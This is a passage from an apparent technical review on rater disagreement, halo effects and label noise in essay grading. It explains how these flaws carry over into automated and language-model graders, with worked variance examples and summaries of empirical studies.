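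When a rater regrades a response and changes the grade, as Edgeworth's geometry teacher did, the rater could have been careless or undecided. A rater who makes a slip on 5% of yes/no decisions will give two different grades to the same response 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a rater who finds both grades reasonable and chooses at random. One changed grade is therefore not enough to tell which happened, but a response on which many raters change their minds is probably ambiguous.

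Regrading also misses some ambiguity. A rater who finds two grades reasonable but always chooses the lower one will give the same grade every time. To find these cases, a researcher has to ask raters for every grade they could defend, or show them a colleague's grade and ask whether it is acceptable.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analyzed data in which annotators judged one another's labels. It used a statistical model to separate the effects of item difficulty, annotator strictness, and patterns of agreement between particular annotators. All three contributed to the disagreement, which the paper concludes was systematic rather than random noise around one correct answer. Systematic disagreement can still include error, because a rater who has misunderstood an instruction will make the same mistake on every response.

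Raters' reasons can expose such mistakes. Weber-Genzel and colleagues (2024), as summarized in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), define an annotation error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as carelessness, a misunderstood instruction or a technical fault. By this definition, whether a grade is an error depends on the rater's reason for it. Rater B's grade is defensible if they withheld the energy point because "less energy" might only mean tiredness, but it is an error if they never read the end of the sentence.

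Asking raters for their reasons takes much more of their time, and the reasons they give may be inaccurate. Oesterling and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people often cannot report accurately how they reached a decision. Some explanations are justifications invented afterward. Language models' explanations may be unreliable too, although *Towards Transparent AI Grading* (2025) tests whether variety in those explanations can signal disagreement among human graders.

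Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each rater's rules from the rater's labels. They worked with texts that people or language models had labeled safe or unsafe. Software records which of 483 concepts, such as weapons or ammunition, appear in each text. A simple model then learns which concepts lead a particular rater to choose "unsafe", and researchers can compare the models for different raters. The models predicted the labels of language-model raters with more than 80% accuracy. For essay grading, the method would need a suitable list of concepts and many grades from each identifiable rater.

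### Noise to remove or information to keep

Machine learning researchers have long assumed that each item has one correct label. On this view, disagreement is a defect in the data that developers should remove by training raters better, averaging their grades or taking a majority vote. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) places a 2009 paper by Beata Beigman Klebanov and Eyal Beigman in this tradition and contrasts it with work by Uma and colleagues (2021), who regard disagreement as plausible or informative.

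In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), the computational linguist Barbara Plank argues that researchers should preserve disagreement among careful annotators when they collect data and when they train and evaluate models, because it contains information about the item and how people interpret it. One way to preserve it is to use soft labels, which give the share of raters who chose each grade.

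Some of the evidence for this position comes from datasets in which people compare or rate responses from language models. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites an analysis of two such datasets in which over 30% of examples contained disagreement, and fewer than 25% of those disagreements were purely errors. These proportions don't transfer directly to education, because people may reasonably want different things from a chatbot, while an exam board can decide what a biology answer must contain.

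Supporters of a single correct label have a good argument that students need one result, and that it should not depend on which rater they get. Much disagreement also disappears when raters discuss examples and agree on rules, as the two biology experts did. This would be hard to explain if all disagreement reflected legitimate differences of opinion.

The reliability of averaged grades is a weaker argument for the same side. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a 1968 study of 17 American law professors in which a single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58 and the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. But a panel split between two ideas of a good legal answer could also produce a stable average.

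Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry that when a language model imposes one interpretation of a contested term, its definite labels hide which cases were borderline, and later systems may reuse those labels as facts. People and institutions also impose interpretations, but usually through identifiable decision-makers whose decisions others can challenge. A single language model can apply its interpretation to far more cases, often with no way to appeal. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose one meaning to be useful, and object only when the choice causes one of these harms.

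For grading, the two positions conflict mainly over what to store. A testing program can report one grade to the student and still keep each rater's grade and identity, along with the rater's reasons for a sample of responses. The program can then average the grades later if the disagreement turns out to be noise, whereas storing only the average would permanently lose the disagreement.

### What clearer rubrics can and cannot fix

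Rewording a rubric helps most when the rubric caused the disagreement. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* cites evidence that rubrics increase agreement between human raters, especially rubrics that score separate criteria, are written for one task, and come with sample answers or rater training. In German law schools, some graders note how many points each part of the expected solution is worth, and a few use a binding grading sheet, which narrows the spread between graders. Binding points remove the problem of unstated weights.

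Clearer instructions can also save money on ratings. In a simulation by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item was enough to select a good judge when the form told raters what to do with undecided cases. Without that instruction, selecting an equally good judge took three ratings per item.

A more detailed rubric does not always make grades more reliable. In a small comparison in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, the reliability of grades from six language models was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer. When a question has an official answer, providing it may matter more than providing detailed criteria. *Autorubric* also does not show that rewriting criteria helps, since it identified which criteria produced more disagreement but did not test new versions of them.

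Raters can also apply explicit wording with different strictness. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a physiology question whose rubric required an answer to identify the hormone motilin and mention the migrating motor complex, a pattern of movement in the gut. One response chose motilin but gave an incomplete explanation, and the LLM judges penalized it to different degrees. The paper attributes this to strictness, not ambiguity. But the rubric was less explicit about the penalty than about the content, and a fixed deduction for each missing item would probably have removed some of the difference. A stronger example is a medical ethics question whose rubric required a statement that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. One response argued the opposite, and the judges still differed on the score.

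Clarifying a grading criterion sometimes requires a decision about values. Oesterling and colleagues discuss a policy that AI outputs should encourage freedom, equality and a sense of brotherhood. Anyone who defines these words precisely has to decide whose understanding of them to use. Raters may then apply the definition consistently and still disagree with it.

Graders also can't tell from a rubric what a student meant. An exam board could add a rule that "less energy" earns the biology point only if the student mentions cells or respiration. Raters A and B would then both withhold the point, even from a student who understood the process but described it loosely. If the board instead accepted the phrase, both raters would award the point even to a student who was only repeating that the man felt weak. Under either rule, the raters would agree completely on this answer, but some students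 would get the wrong grade.

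## Overlapping criteria and the halo effect

In most datasets, trait scores are correlated, so an essay with a high grade for organization usually has a high grade for vocabulary too. This has three possible causes, only one of which is rater error.

The qualities may go together in the writing itself. Students who read widely tend to know more words and to order their ideas better. Researchers call this correlation true halo, and accurate labels should reflect it.

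A rater's overall impression can also influence the rating of every trait, an effect that researchers call illusory halo, or often just halo. A rater who enjoys an essay may give it a 4 for vocabulary without looking closely at the words. *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity* (Humphry and Heldsinger, 2014) traces the term to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who noted in 1920 that ratings of the same man for intelligence, industry and technical skill were very highly and very evenly correlated. *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) describes two other causes. One striking feature, such as legible handwriting, may dominate the rater's judgment, or the rater may not understand how the criteria differ.

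A rubric may describe the same quality under two criteria. Humphry and Heldsinger found this overlap in a rubric for stories by schoolchildren in Western Australia. The second level for "form of writing" required a beginning, a complication and two or more events in sequence. The second level for "text organisation" required two or more connected ideas, which almost any story that meets the first requirement has. A rater who gives matching grades on these two criteria has followed the rubric correctly, but the total score counts one quality twice. The same can happen when developers turn rubric scores into rewards for a language model.

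### Why a correlation cannot reveal halo

Suppose a rater grades two traits, and each grade is the sum of three parts:

X₁ = T₁ + H + e₁ and X₂ = T₂ + H + e₂

T₁ and T₂ are the true trait scores, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. H is the rater's overall impression, which has variance 0.5 and enters both grades. The errors e₁ and e₂ also have variance 0.5 each. The impression and the errors are independent of everything else. The correlation between the two grades is their covariance divided by their variance:

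| What the grades contain | Variance of each grade | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True scores only | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| True scores and impression | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| True scores and error | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| True scores, impression and error | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

The impression raises the correlation to 0.67, and the error brings it back to exactly 0.50. Even a researcher who knew the true correlation would wrongly conclude that there was no halo, because the observed correlation is the same. If the error variance were 1 instead of 0.5, the observed correlation would be 0.40, lower than the true one despite the halo. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* (Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe, 1990) discusses several studies with this result, in which true halo exceeded observed halo.

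Comparing grades from two raters shows how much of the correlation between traits is due to halo. Suppose rater B's impression and errors are the same size as rater A's but independent of them. Rater A's grade for the first trait and rater B's grade for the second share only the true covariance of 0.5, so they correlate at 0.5/2.0 = 0.25. When one rater grades both traits, the correlation is 0.50, and the difference of 0.25 is due to halo.

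Residual correlations use the same idea. A researcher estimates each essay's true score on each trait, for example from expert grades, and subtracts it from the rater's grade to get a residual. Rater A's residuals are H + e₁ and H + e₂, which correlate at 0.5 but would not correlate at all without halo. The estimates have to be specific to each trait, because if the researcher subtracts only one general quality score per essay, a real link between, say, grammar and vocabulary will stay in the residuals and look like halo.

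Neither method works if raters share an impression. If bad spelling puts off both raters equally, H is the same for both, and the correlation across raters also rises to 0.50. The "true" scores would be affected too if the experts who set them reacted the same way.

### Separate raters for each trait

In *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012) made this comparison with raters at the testing company Pearson. Six groups of about 40 raters graded the same 2,000 responses to a seventh-grade writing task on a scale from 0 to 3. Four groups each graded a single trait: idea development, organization, voice or conventions. The fifth group graded all four, and the sixth gave one holistic score. Two raters from each group graded every response, and the researchers added the two grades together.

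| Pair of traits | Correlation, different raters for each trait | Correlation, same raters for all traits |
|---|---|---|
| Development and organization | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Development and voice | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Organization and voice | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Development and conventions | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Organization and conventions | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Voice and conventions | 0.50 | 0.62 |

All six correlations were 0.12 to 0.17 higher when the same raters graded every trait. The researchers did not assign raters to groups at random, but the groups had similar agreement rates in both training and the real grading, so differences in skill probably don't explain the gap.

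Raters who graded all four traits also agreed slightly less on each trait. Lai and colleagues suggest that judging several things at once makes it harder to be consistent. The halo effect would also lower agreement, because each rater's personal impression adds variance that a second rater does not share.

Even so, most of the similarity between traits remained when different raters graded them. The average correlation was 0.67 with the same raters and 0.54 with different ones. In a second analysis, Lai and colleagues left out the group that had graded all four traits and corrected for measurement error. Voice and organization then correlated at 0.99, and voice and development at 0.87. The researchers concluded that the grades measured at most two distinct qualities, conventions and the other three traits combined, and these two correlated at 0.85. However, their fit statistics gave conflicting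 results on the number of qualities, and some supported four.

Lai and colleagues also fitted a model in which each grade depends partly on the trait and partly on the grading method. Among raters who graded every trait, the method component was strongest for organization and weakest for conventions, which suggests that organization is more closely tied to overall impressions. But the single-trait raters' grades also had a large shared component, although none of these raters had graded a second trait. It correlated at 0.91 with the component in the other group, a result Lai and colleagues call odd. Much of the shared component may be general writing quality. In that case, the model removed true halo along with the illusory kind, and its estimate that development and conventions are almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.11) is not credible. Alternatively, raters who never saw each other's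 grades may have reacted to the same irrelevant features.

### How spelling affects other grades

Experiments that change only one feature of a text can detect such a shared reaction. Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!*, took four essays by learners of English and made two versions of each, one with a single spelling or punctuation error per 100 words and the other with seven. Fifty-one trainee teachers each graded four essays on seven traits, each on a four-level scale. More errors lowered the average grade for grammar from 2.82 to 2.24, for vocabulary from 2.74 to 2.31, for paragraph organization from 2.78 to 2.46, and for support of arguments from 2.84 to 2.64. Only the grade for the introduction and conclusion did not fall significantly.

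Some of the drop in grammar scores may come from overlapping criteria. The added errors included missing full stops, which a rater could reasonably treat as faulty sentences. Overlap does not explain the drop in scores for support of arguments, since the arguments were identical in both versions.

In a second experiment with 66 trainees, Jansen and colleagues told some of them beforehand that spelling errors strongly influence teachers' judgments. The warning reduced the effect of spelling errors on the grades for arguments, vocabulary and task completion, but did not significantly reduce it for grammar, paragraph organization, or the introduction and conclusion.

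*Pursuing fair writing assessment* (Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern without altering any texts. It compared grades given by 200 trainee teachers with expert grades on nine aspects of sixth-graders' stories. Spelling and vocabulary had the most influence on grades for other aspects. The trainees' grades for communicative effect and for grammar each depended mainly on other qualities of the story. Both studies used trainees, who may be more prone to the halo effect than professional raters.

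Eckes and Jin looked for halo among trained raters of TestDaF, the German test in which rater severity had mattered so much. Their model classes raters as normal if each criterion has its own difficulty for them, and as halo raters if all criteria are equally difficult. None of the 18 raters who graded three criteria clearly belonged to the halo class, but three of the 12 who graded nine criteria did. Allowing for halo changed an examinee's rank by only about one place on average.

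This evidence is encouraging but not strong. Raters graded only 30 to 36 essays each on average, and many of the criteria were about equally difficult, which makes the two classes hard to tell apart. The model can also miss a rater who grades grammar half a point lower than content on every essay but ranks the essays in the same order on both.

### Changing the order of the criteria

Raters often grade traits in the order the rubric lists them, so one grade may influence the next. In an experiment on this effect, 11 newly trained Korean raters graded 30 English essays three times, with at least a week between sessions. The screen showed one criterion at a time and did not let raters go back. The criteria appeared in the order content, organization, vocabulary and language use in one session, in reverse order in another, and in random order in a third. Four experts, who had graded only one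 criterion per session, had rated nearly all the essays as stronger on some criteria than on others.

The researcher measured how clearly the grades separated the criteria by difficulty. The separation index was 4.7 with the criteria in standard order, 4.4 in reverse order and 6.4 in random order, which suggests less halo when the order was random. The standard and reverse orders both put similar criteria together, pairing content with organization and vocabulary with language use. A random order sometimes separates these pairs.

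The practical effect was small. In every order, the average grades for the easiest and hardest criteria differed by no more than half a point on a seven-point scale. Two of the 11 raters showed signs of halo regardless of the order. The index has the same weakness as Eckes and Jin's model, because it compares the criteria's average difficulty rather than the profiles of individual essays.

### Rubrics shaped like a grid

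The Western Australian rubric had nine criteria, seven of them scored from 0 to 7. About 200 raters a year used it to grade stories by about 87,000 students. The total scores peaked at or near 9, 18 and 27, the totals for a student with all 1s, all 2s or all 3s. About 55% of students had the same score on at least seven of the nine criteria.

Humphry and Heldsinger first suspected an ordinary halo effect. To test this, they had 27 raters grade 632 stories, with each rater grading only one criterion. The pattern remained even though no rater knew the other grades. They then rewrote the overlapping descriptions and kept the number of levels the same. In a trial with 20 raters and 300 stories, this reduced the pattern only modestly.

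They argue that the grid itself forces raters to give similar grades. If a rubric has eight levels for a quality in which raters can see only three, they have to invent distinctions, and the easiest way is to repeat the grade they would give the whole text. If it has too few levels, raters can't record differences they see.

The team then compared about 100 sample stories and gave each criterion as many levels as they could distinguish, such as three for paragraphing and seven for vocabulary. The three peaks had appeared in five successive years with the old rubric, but scores from the new one had a single peak in each of the next three years. The new scores correlated at 0.92 with a ranking that judges made by comparing pairs of texts. Internal reliability fell from 0.96 to 0.94, but Humphry and Heldsinger point out that the halo effect inflates this statistic, since it counts the same grade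 repeated nine times as consistency.

The change in the scores is convincing evidence that the old rubric caused the peaks, but weaker evidence that giving criteria different numbers of levels reduces the halo effect. The new rubric also had different criteria and descriptions. And when the scales differ in length, a rater who still relies on an overall impression can no longer give every criterion the same score, so the peaks could shrink even if the rater's judgment did not improve. Humphry and Heldsinger report that raters' comments and scoring patterns pointed to more independent judgments, but the single-peaked distribution alone would not establish this.

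### What a multi-trait grader learns

An AI grader trained on several trait scores may learn little more than one overall score. Shibata and Uto (2022), in *Analytic Automated Essay Scoring based on Deep Neural Networks*, tested how many separate qualities a grader needs to predict the trait labels for the ASAP essays. Their neural network reduces each essay to a few numbers, θ, which represent the writer's abilities. The probability of score k on trait m is then proportional to

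exp(k · αₘ·θ + βₘ₁ + … + βₘₖ)

Here αₘ describes how strongly trait m depends on each ability, and the β values describe how hard it is to reach each score. With one ability, a single number determines the predictions for every trait.

The average QWK was 0.652 with one ability, 0.671 with two and 0.667 with three. A conventional network with a separate output section for each trait reached 0.680. An analysis of the data's dimensionality suggested that one ability was enough for each of the eight prompts.

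Shibata and Uto show predictions for five essays from the one-ability version. Four of the essays received the same grade on all five traits, and the fifth received only 5s and 6s. A model with one ability produces such flat profiles largely by design. More importantly, this restriction lowered QWK by less than 0.03, so training on these labels did little to reward learning more than one ability. A developer who checks QWK trait by trait could therefore see good results from a grader that cannot tell a student's strengths from weaknesses.

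Shibata and Uto conclude that the trait scores may fail to measure several aspects of ability. The number of abilities does not show whether true halo, illusory halo or the rubric is responsible. The second ability also differs from the one in the Pearson data, where conventions were separate from everything else. In the ASAP prompt that Shibata and Uto examined closely, conventions grouped with organization, word choice and sentence fluency, and content was closer to the overall score.

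Some design choices can strengthen halo already in the labels. *Prompt- and Trait Relation-aware Cross-prompt Essay Trait Scoring* (2023) adds a term to the training loss that makes predicted trait scores more alike when the human scores for those traits correlate. This helps if the traits are really related, but if the correlation comes from the raters' halo, the grader learns to copy it. *A Unified Framework to Elicit Structured Feedback for Interpretable Multi-Trait Essay Scoring* (2026) starts with 34 traits and keeps the 20 that correlate most with the overall score, partly because minor traits may add noise. A rater's overall impression also raises these correlations, so the rule may keep the traits with the most halo and discard those that add separate information.

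Trait labels are less uniform in *ICLE++* (2026), a collection of 1,006 essays. Many of the correlations between traits are fairly weak, and thesis clarity correlates at only 0.50 with overall quality. The paper interprets this as a sign that the traits capture different things. That is plausible, but random error also weakens correlations, as the worked example showed.

### When halo is harmless or useful

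Some researchers argue that halo does little harm and can even make scores more accurate. Klusmann, Knorr and Hampe (2022) explain in *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings* that an overall impression can improve specific ratings if it is a good guide to performance. In that case, trying to remove halo could do more harm than good.

The worked example shows when this is true. Suppose a testing program reports only the sum of the two trait grades. Without halo, the true scores contribute a variance of 3 to the sum and the errors contribute 1, so true quality accounts for 75% of the variance. If the rater's impression is unrelated to quality, it adds another 2 to the variance, and the share falls to 50%. The impression shifts both grades in the same direction, so it doesn't partly cancel in the sum as the errors do. If the impression instead perfectly reflects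 the combined quality of both traits, it strengthens the true part of the sum, and the share rises to 91%.

First impressions seem to contain some real information. Klusmann and colleagues studied 196 applicants to a German medical school, each of whom completed a series of five-minute interviews and role plays. Raters recorded a first impression within 30 seconds and rated the applicant's performance afterward. Both ratings weakly predicted scores on tests of communication skills 18 months later, and combining them predicted the scores no better than using either one alone. First impressions may be less informative in grading written arguments, because spelling is less relevant to the quality of an argument than a person's manner is to communication skills.

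The defense of halo therefore applies best to total scores. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021), for example, uses trait scores to help predict the overall score, and reports that trait and overall scores correlate above 0.7 in all its essay sets. If the overall score is the only output, it matters less why the traits correlate. Halo harms feedback even when the total score is accurate. Jansen and colleagues give the example of a student who is told that her argument is poor when the problem is her spelling. She might rewrite a good argument and leave the misspelled words.

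### Remedies

If separate raters cannot distinguish two traits, the simplest solution is to merge them. When the correlation is 0.99, as it was between voice and organization in the Pearson study, a second score adds almost no information. A correlation of 0.85 is a harder case because 28% of the variance in one trait is independent of the other (1 − 0.85² = 0.28), which could matter to a student with good ideas and poor punctuation. The decision to merge should be based on grades from separate raters, since halo can make distinct traits look identical when one rater scores both.

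A rubric that describes the same quality under more than one criterion needs to be changed. Its writers can assign each quality to one criterion and base the number of levels on real responses. The Australian trials suggest that rewording will not be enough if the rubric keeps its grid.

Having a different rater for each trait prevents one grade from influencing the next, but with four traits and two raters per trait, every essay must be read eight times instead of twice. It also doesn't stop raters from reacting to irrelevant features. Jansen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which teachers who were supposed to grade only content still gave lower grades to essays with more spelling errors. Correcting the spelling before raters judge the argument would address this more directly. The researcher in the criterion-order experiment also corrected punctuation errors in advance as a precaution.

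A team that cannot afford separate raters for every essay can use them on a random sample. If two traits correlate much more strongly in the main dataset than in the sample, with the same number of raters per grade, the trait labels probably reflect a halo effect. The team can then regrade those traits, merge them or report only the total.

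## How noise in the labels passes into the trained grader

The harm label noise does to a trained grader depends more on the noise's pattern than on its amount. In the ten-essay example, the severe rater and the inconsistent rater were both wrong by one point on every essay. A model trained on thousands of the severe rater's grades would also grade a point too low. A model trained on the inconsistent rater's grades could come close to the true scores, as long as nothing in an essay predicts whether the rater's grade is too high or too low.

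### What squared-error training learns

Let Z be the text of a response, Y its label and f the model's prediction. For a given text z, the expected squared error is

E[(Y − f)² | Z = z] = Var(Y | Z = z) + (E[Y | Z = z] − f)²

The first term does not depend on the prediction. Training can lower the loss only by moving f toward E[Y | Z = z], the average label for that text. Writing the label as true score plus error, Y = T + ε, gives

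E[Y | Z] = E[T | Z] + E[ε | Z]

If the error averages zero for every text, the last term disappears, and noisy labels lead to the same target as perfect ones, but the model needs more data to find it. In a linear model with p coefficients and n training responses, estimation adds roughly p · Var(Y | Z) / n to the squared error, so if that variance doubles, the model needs twice as many responses for the same accuracy.

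If the text predicts the error, the last term is not zero, and the model learns the error as part of the grade. The usual assumptions of classical test theory do not rule this out. Uto assumes that the labels for responses with the same true score average to that score, but those labels can still contain errors that depend on the text. Suppose raters give long essays half a point too much and short essays half a point too little, and half of the essays at every quality level are long. The model then learns to reward length, even though the errors average to zero at each true score.

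### A severe rater and two topics

Suppose essays on topics A and B are equally good, and each essay gets one grade. One rater gives grades one point too low and grades 80% of the essays on topic A but 20% of those on topic B. The other raters are accurate on average. The labels are then on average 0.8 points too low for topic A and 0.2 for topic B. The model has no information about who graded an essay, but it can recognize the topic, so it learns to grade essays on topic A 0.6 points lower than equally good essays on topic B.

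More data of the same kind does not help, because it only makes the model's estimate of the gap between topics more precise. If labels within each topic have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the gap is 0.14 points with 100 essays per topic and 0.014 with 10,000.

A test on held-out essays will not reveal the problem either if the same raters graded them in the same proportions. The biased model, which has learned the gap, will look more accurate than a model that predicts every true score exactly, because the rater's severity adds 0.16 to the biased model's squared error and 0.50 to the other's.

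If the severe rater instead graded half of the essays on each topic, both averages would fall by 0.5 points and the gap would disappear. The model's scores would still be too low, but adding half a point to each would correct them.

A model can only learn errors that are related to something in its input. If raters mark down untidy handwriting and the model is trained on typed transcripts, their habit becomes random noise, unless students with untidy handwriting also differ in what they write. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves, for squared error and linear models, that a trained model inherits only the part of its supervisors' error that it can represent. In one of the paper's examples, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the models trained on them have errors of 3 and 6. By the same reasoning, a more powerful model may copy more of the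 raters' habits, because it can detect more of the features that trigger them.

### Random and systematic errors in experiments

Neural networks can tolerate a lot of random error in their training labels. *Who Said What* (2017) describes an experiment with images of handwritten digits. With correct training labels, the best network misclassified 1.01% of test images. When the researchers replaced half of the training labels with random wrong digits, the error rate rose to only 2.29%, and with 80% of the labels wrong it was 8.23%. The network can still learn the correct digit because the wrong labels are spread over nine other digits. Even when 80% of the labels are wrong, 20% of the images of a given digit have the correct label, and only about 9% have any particular wrong one. If the wrong labels for 7s had all been 1s, the network would have learned to call a 7 a 1.

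*Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) compared random labelling errors with systematic ones. At the time, computational linguists widely regarded a kappa of 0.8 as proof that labels were good enough, and 0.67 as tolerable. Reidsma and Carletta simulated 3,000 items with five possible labels, corrupted the labels, trained a neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the other 1,000. Because they had created the data, they could compare the network's predictions with both the corrupted labels and the real ones.

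When the errors were random, the network was more accurate than it appeared, because some of the answers counted as mistakes were correct and the labels were wrong. The researchers then simulated a person who overused the rarest label. The network learned to overuse it too, and because the test labels had the same fault, its measured accuracy could be higher than its real accuracy. This overestimate occurred only when kappa was below about 0.55 if the items' features were very strongly related to their real labels, but it could occur even above 0.8 if the relationship was weak. No fixed level of agreement therefore guarantees that labels are safe to train on. In essay grading, a rater with strong centrality similarly overuses the middle grades.

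*Using exemplar responses for training and evaluating automated speech scoring systems* (Loukina, Zechner and colleagues, 2018) tested how ordinary noise in real scores affects a trained grader. The study used about 680,000 spoken answers from an English test, most graded by one rater, and about 16,500 exemplar answers whose scores several experts had agreed on. Two ordinary raters' grades correlated at only 0.59. The best model trained on the large noisy set still correlated at 0.80 with the scores of held-out exemplars, compared with 0.79 for the best model trained on exemplars.

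The noise mattered more in small training sets. With 1,000 training answers, a linear model reached 0.74 on the exemplars after training on ordinary grades and 0.77 after training on expert-checked ones. With about 12,400 answers, the figures were 0.78 and 0.79. The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of label noise, because the exemplars were also clearer examples of each score level. It also provides little evidence about systematic error, since a bias shared by the ordinary raters and the experts would appear in both sets.

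### Errors concentrated on hard responses

Random errors are often more common on some responses than on others. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009), in *Learning with Annotation Noise*, describe an extreme case in which everyone agrees on easy items, but each person labels hard items at random and may favor one label. They ask how many easy test items a model will get wrong because of hard items in its training data, a problem they call hard case bias.

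How much hard case bias a trained grader has depends on the training method. If the method minimizes the number of misclassified training items, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√N in the worst case, where N is the number of training items. With 10,000 items, 15% of them hard, a bias of about 1% remains possible. But this method takes too much computation on large datasets, so developers use substitutes, many of which penalize a mistake more heavily the farther the item lies from the boundary between two classes.

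Hard items can distort some training methods' decision boundary if they form a cluster far from it. About half of them have the wrong label, and each mislabeled item pulls the boundary toward the cluster, until easy items in between fall on the wrong side. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov show that for one of these methods, the voted perceptron, the share of misclassified easy items can stay constant no matter how large the dataset gets. Their argument uses a simplified version of the algorithm and items deliberately arranged to cause trouble, so it shows a risk rather than a typical result.

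In the speech data, Loukina and colleagues found only mild signs of hard case bias. They tested seven training methods. With one of them, a linear support vector regression, the model's scores correlated with the exemplar scores at 0.767 after training on ordinary grades and at 0.782 after training on exemplars. Most of the other methods did no worse with ordinary grades than with exemplars, once there were enough ordinary grades to train on.

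For a grader trained with squared error, raters' random choices between defensible grades on hard responses do not shift the training target, as long as the labels average to the true score. But if severe raters tend to choose the lower grade, the average falls below the true score and the model learns to grade ambiguous responses harshly.

### Rules for combining grades

The rule that turns several grades into one label also affects what the model learns. The table shows three invented responses with the same true score, 3. The two-rater columns give the average label over many random pairs.

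| Grades in the rater population | Average of two | Higher of two | Lower of two | Most common grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All give 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3 |
| Half give 2, half give 4 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 2.50 | 2 and 4 tied |
| 60% give 2, 20% give 4, 20% give 5 | 3.00 | 3.64 | 2.36 | 2 |

Taking the higher grade, as ASAP does for prompts 3 to 6, turns random disagreement into systematic error. This inflates grades most for responses that raters disagree on. If those responses share a recognizable feature, such as vague wording, the model learns to reward it. Taking the lower grade teaches the model to penalize it. Extra raters make the distortion worse, because the highest of three grades for the second response averages 3.75. Rounding can have the same effect, since rounding up the average of a 3 and a 4 gives the same label as taking the higher grade.

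A majority vote replaces the average with the most common grade. A classifier, which treats the grades as separate categories, normally estimates how likely each grade is for a given text. If it is trained on single grades, it can learn that 60% of raters would give the third response a 2 and 40% would give it a 4 or 5. Training it on majority votes among many raters teaches it that the grade is almost certainly a 2. Soft labels, which a later section covers, preserve this disagreement.

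Majority voting protects against a few unusual raters. If 80% of raters give a response a 4 and the other 20% are a point too severe, the average is 3.8 but the majority vote is 4. The protection is weaker on scales with many levels. If 45% of raters give a 3, 40% give a 4 and 15% give a 5, the 3 wins although most raters graded higher. Hernández-González, Inza and Lozano likewise found that standard majority voting has limitations with more than two classes and biased labelers.

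### Scores at the ends of the scale

On a scale from 1 to 5, errors at the ends can go in only one direction. Suppose a response deserves a 5, and a rater's impression of it is one point too low a quarter of the time, one point too high a quarter of the time and correct the rest of the time. Impressions that are too high still produce a 5, so the average label is 4.75. With the same error rates, a response that deserves a 1 gets an average label of 1.25, while one that deserves a 3 still averages 3. A model trained on these labels learns to score the best responses too low and the worst too high.

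Larger errors compress the scale more. Uto simulated grades from 0 to 10 and moved any that fell outside the range to the nearest limit. At one of his noise levels, a standard deviation of 2, a response that deserves a 10 would get an average grade of about 9.2. This gap is label noise if the target is the grade an error-free rater would give, but not if the target is the average grade from all qualified raters, because 9.2 is then the true score.

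Predictions can cluster near the middle even when the labels are perfect. If the model can't tell an excellent essay from a good one, its best prediction for both lies between their scores. When predictions minimize squared error, their standard deviation equals the labels' standard deviation multiplied by the correlation between predictions and labels. At a correlation of 0.65, the predictions are 65% as spread out as the labels.

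### From scoring engines to language models

Wind, Wolfe and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets on the Psychometric Quality*, used data from a large writing assessment to examine how rater effects such as severity and centrality carry over into automated essay scores. They concluded that a scoring engine may reproduce effects present in its training grades. The squared-error argument predicts this, but the study predates today's language models.

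Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, fine-tuned five open language models on about 3,900 answers from two computer-science exams, using the average of two graders' marks as the label. Before fine-tuning, the models' average errors ranged from 5.9 marks too low to 9.5 too high. Afterward, all five graded too generously on both exams, by less than one mark on average.

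In nine of ten combinations of model and exam, the model's average distance from the two graders was significantly smaller than the distance between the graders. The researchers did not add rater effects to the labels, so the experiment does not show whether the models would have reproduced one grader's severity or a link between severity and topic.

The fine-tuned models' remaining errors tended to be larger where the two graders disagreed more, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.48. Habibullah and colleagues interpret this as uncertainty about ambiguous parts of the rubric. But when two graders disagree widely, their average is likely to be farther from the true score, so even a model that always gave the true score would show larger errors on those answers.

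Few-shot prompting, in which a developer puts a few graded examples in the prompt, offers much less protection against random error than training on thousands of labels, where errors can average out. A grading mistake in one of four examples affects a quarter of the evidence. *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (Kang and Song, 2024) found that wrong labels in the examples reduce a language model's performance.

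Even correct labels can bias the grades if the examples are unbalanced. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) gave a small language model four examples and asked it to accept or reject answers to questions about videos. With three accepted examples and one rejected, the model accepted 86% of answers on one dataset, while the human consensus accepted 56.5%. On a second dataset, the model accepted 83% and the human consensus 63.5%. With one accepted example and three rejected, the model's acceptance rate was within 1.5 percentage points of the human rate on both datasets.

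Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model already tended to accept responses, so the accepted examples reinforced this tendency while the rejected ones only offset it. The evidence comes from only one judge model and one set of examples for each imbalance, and the set with three accepted examples also had a different mix of question types.

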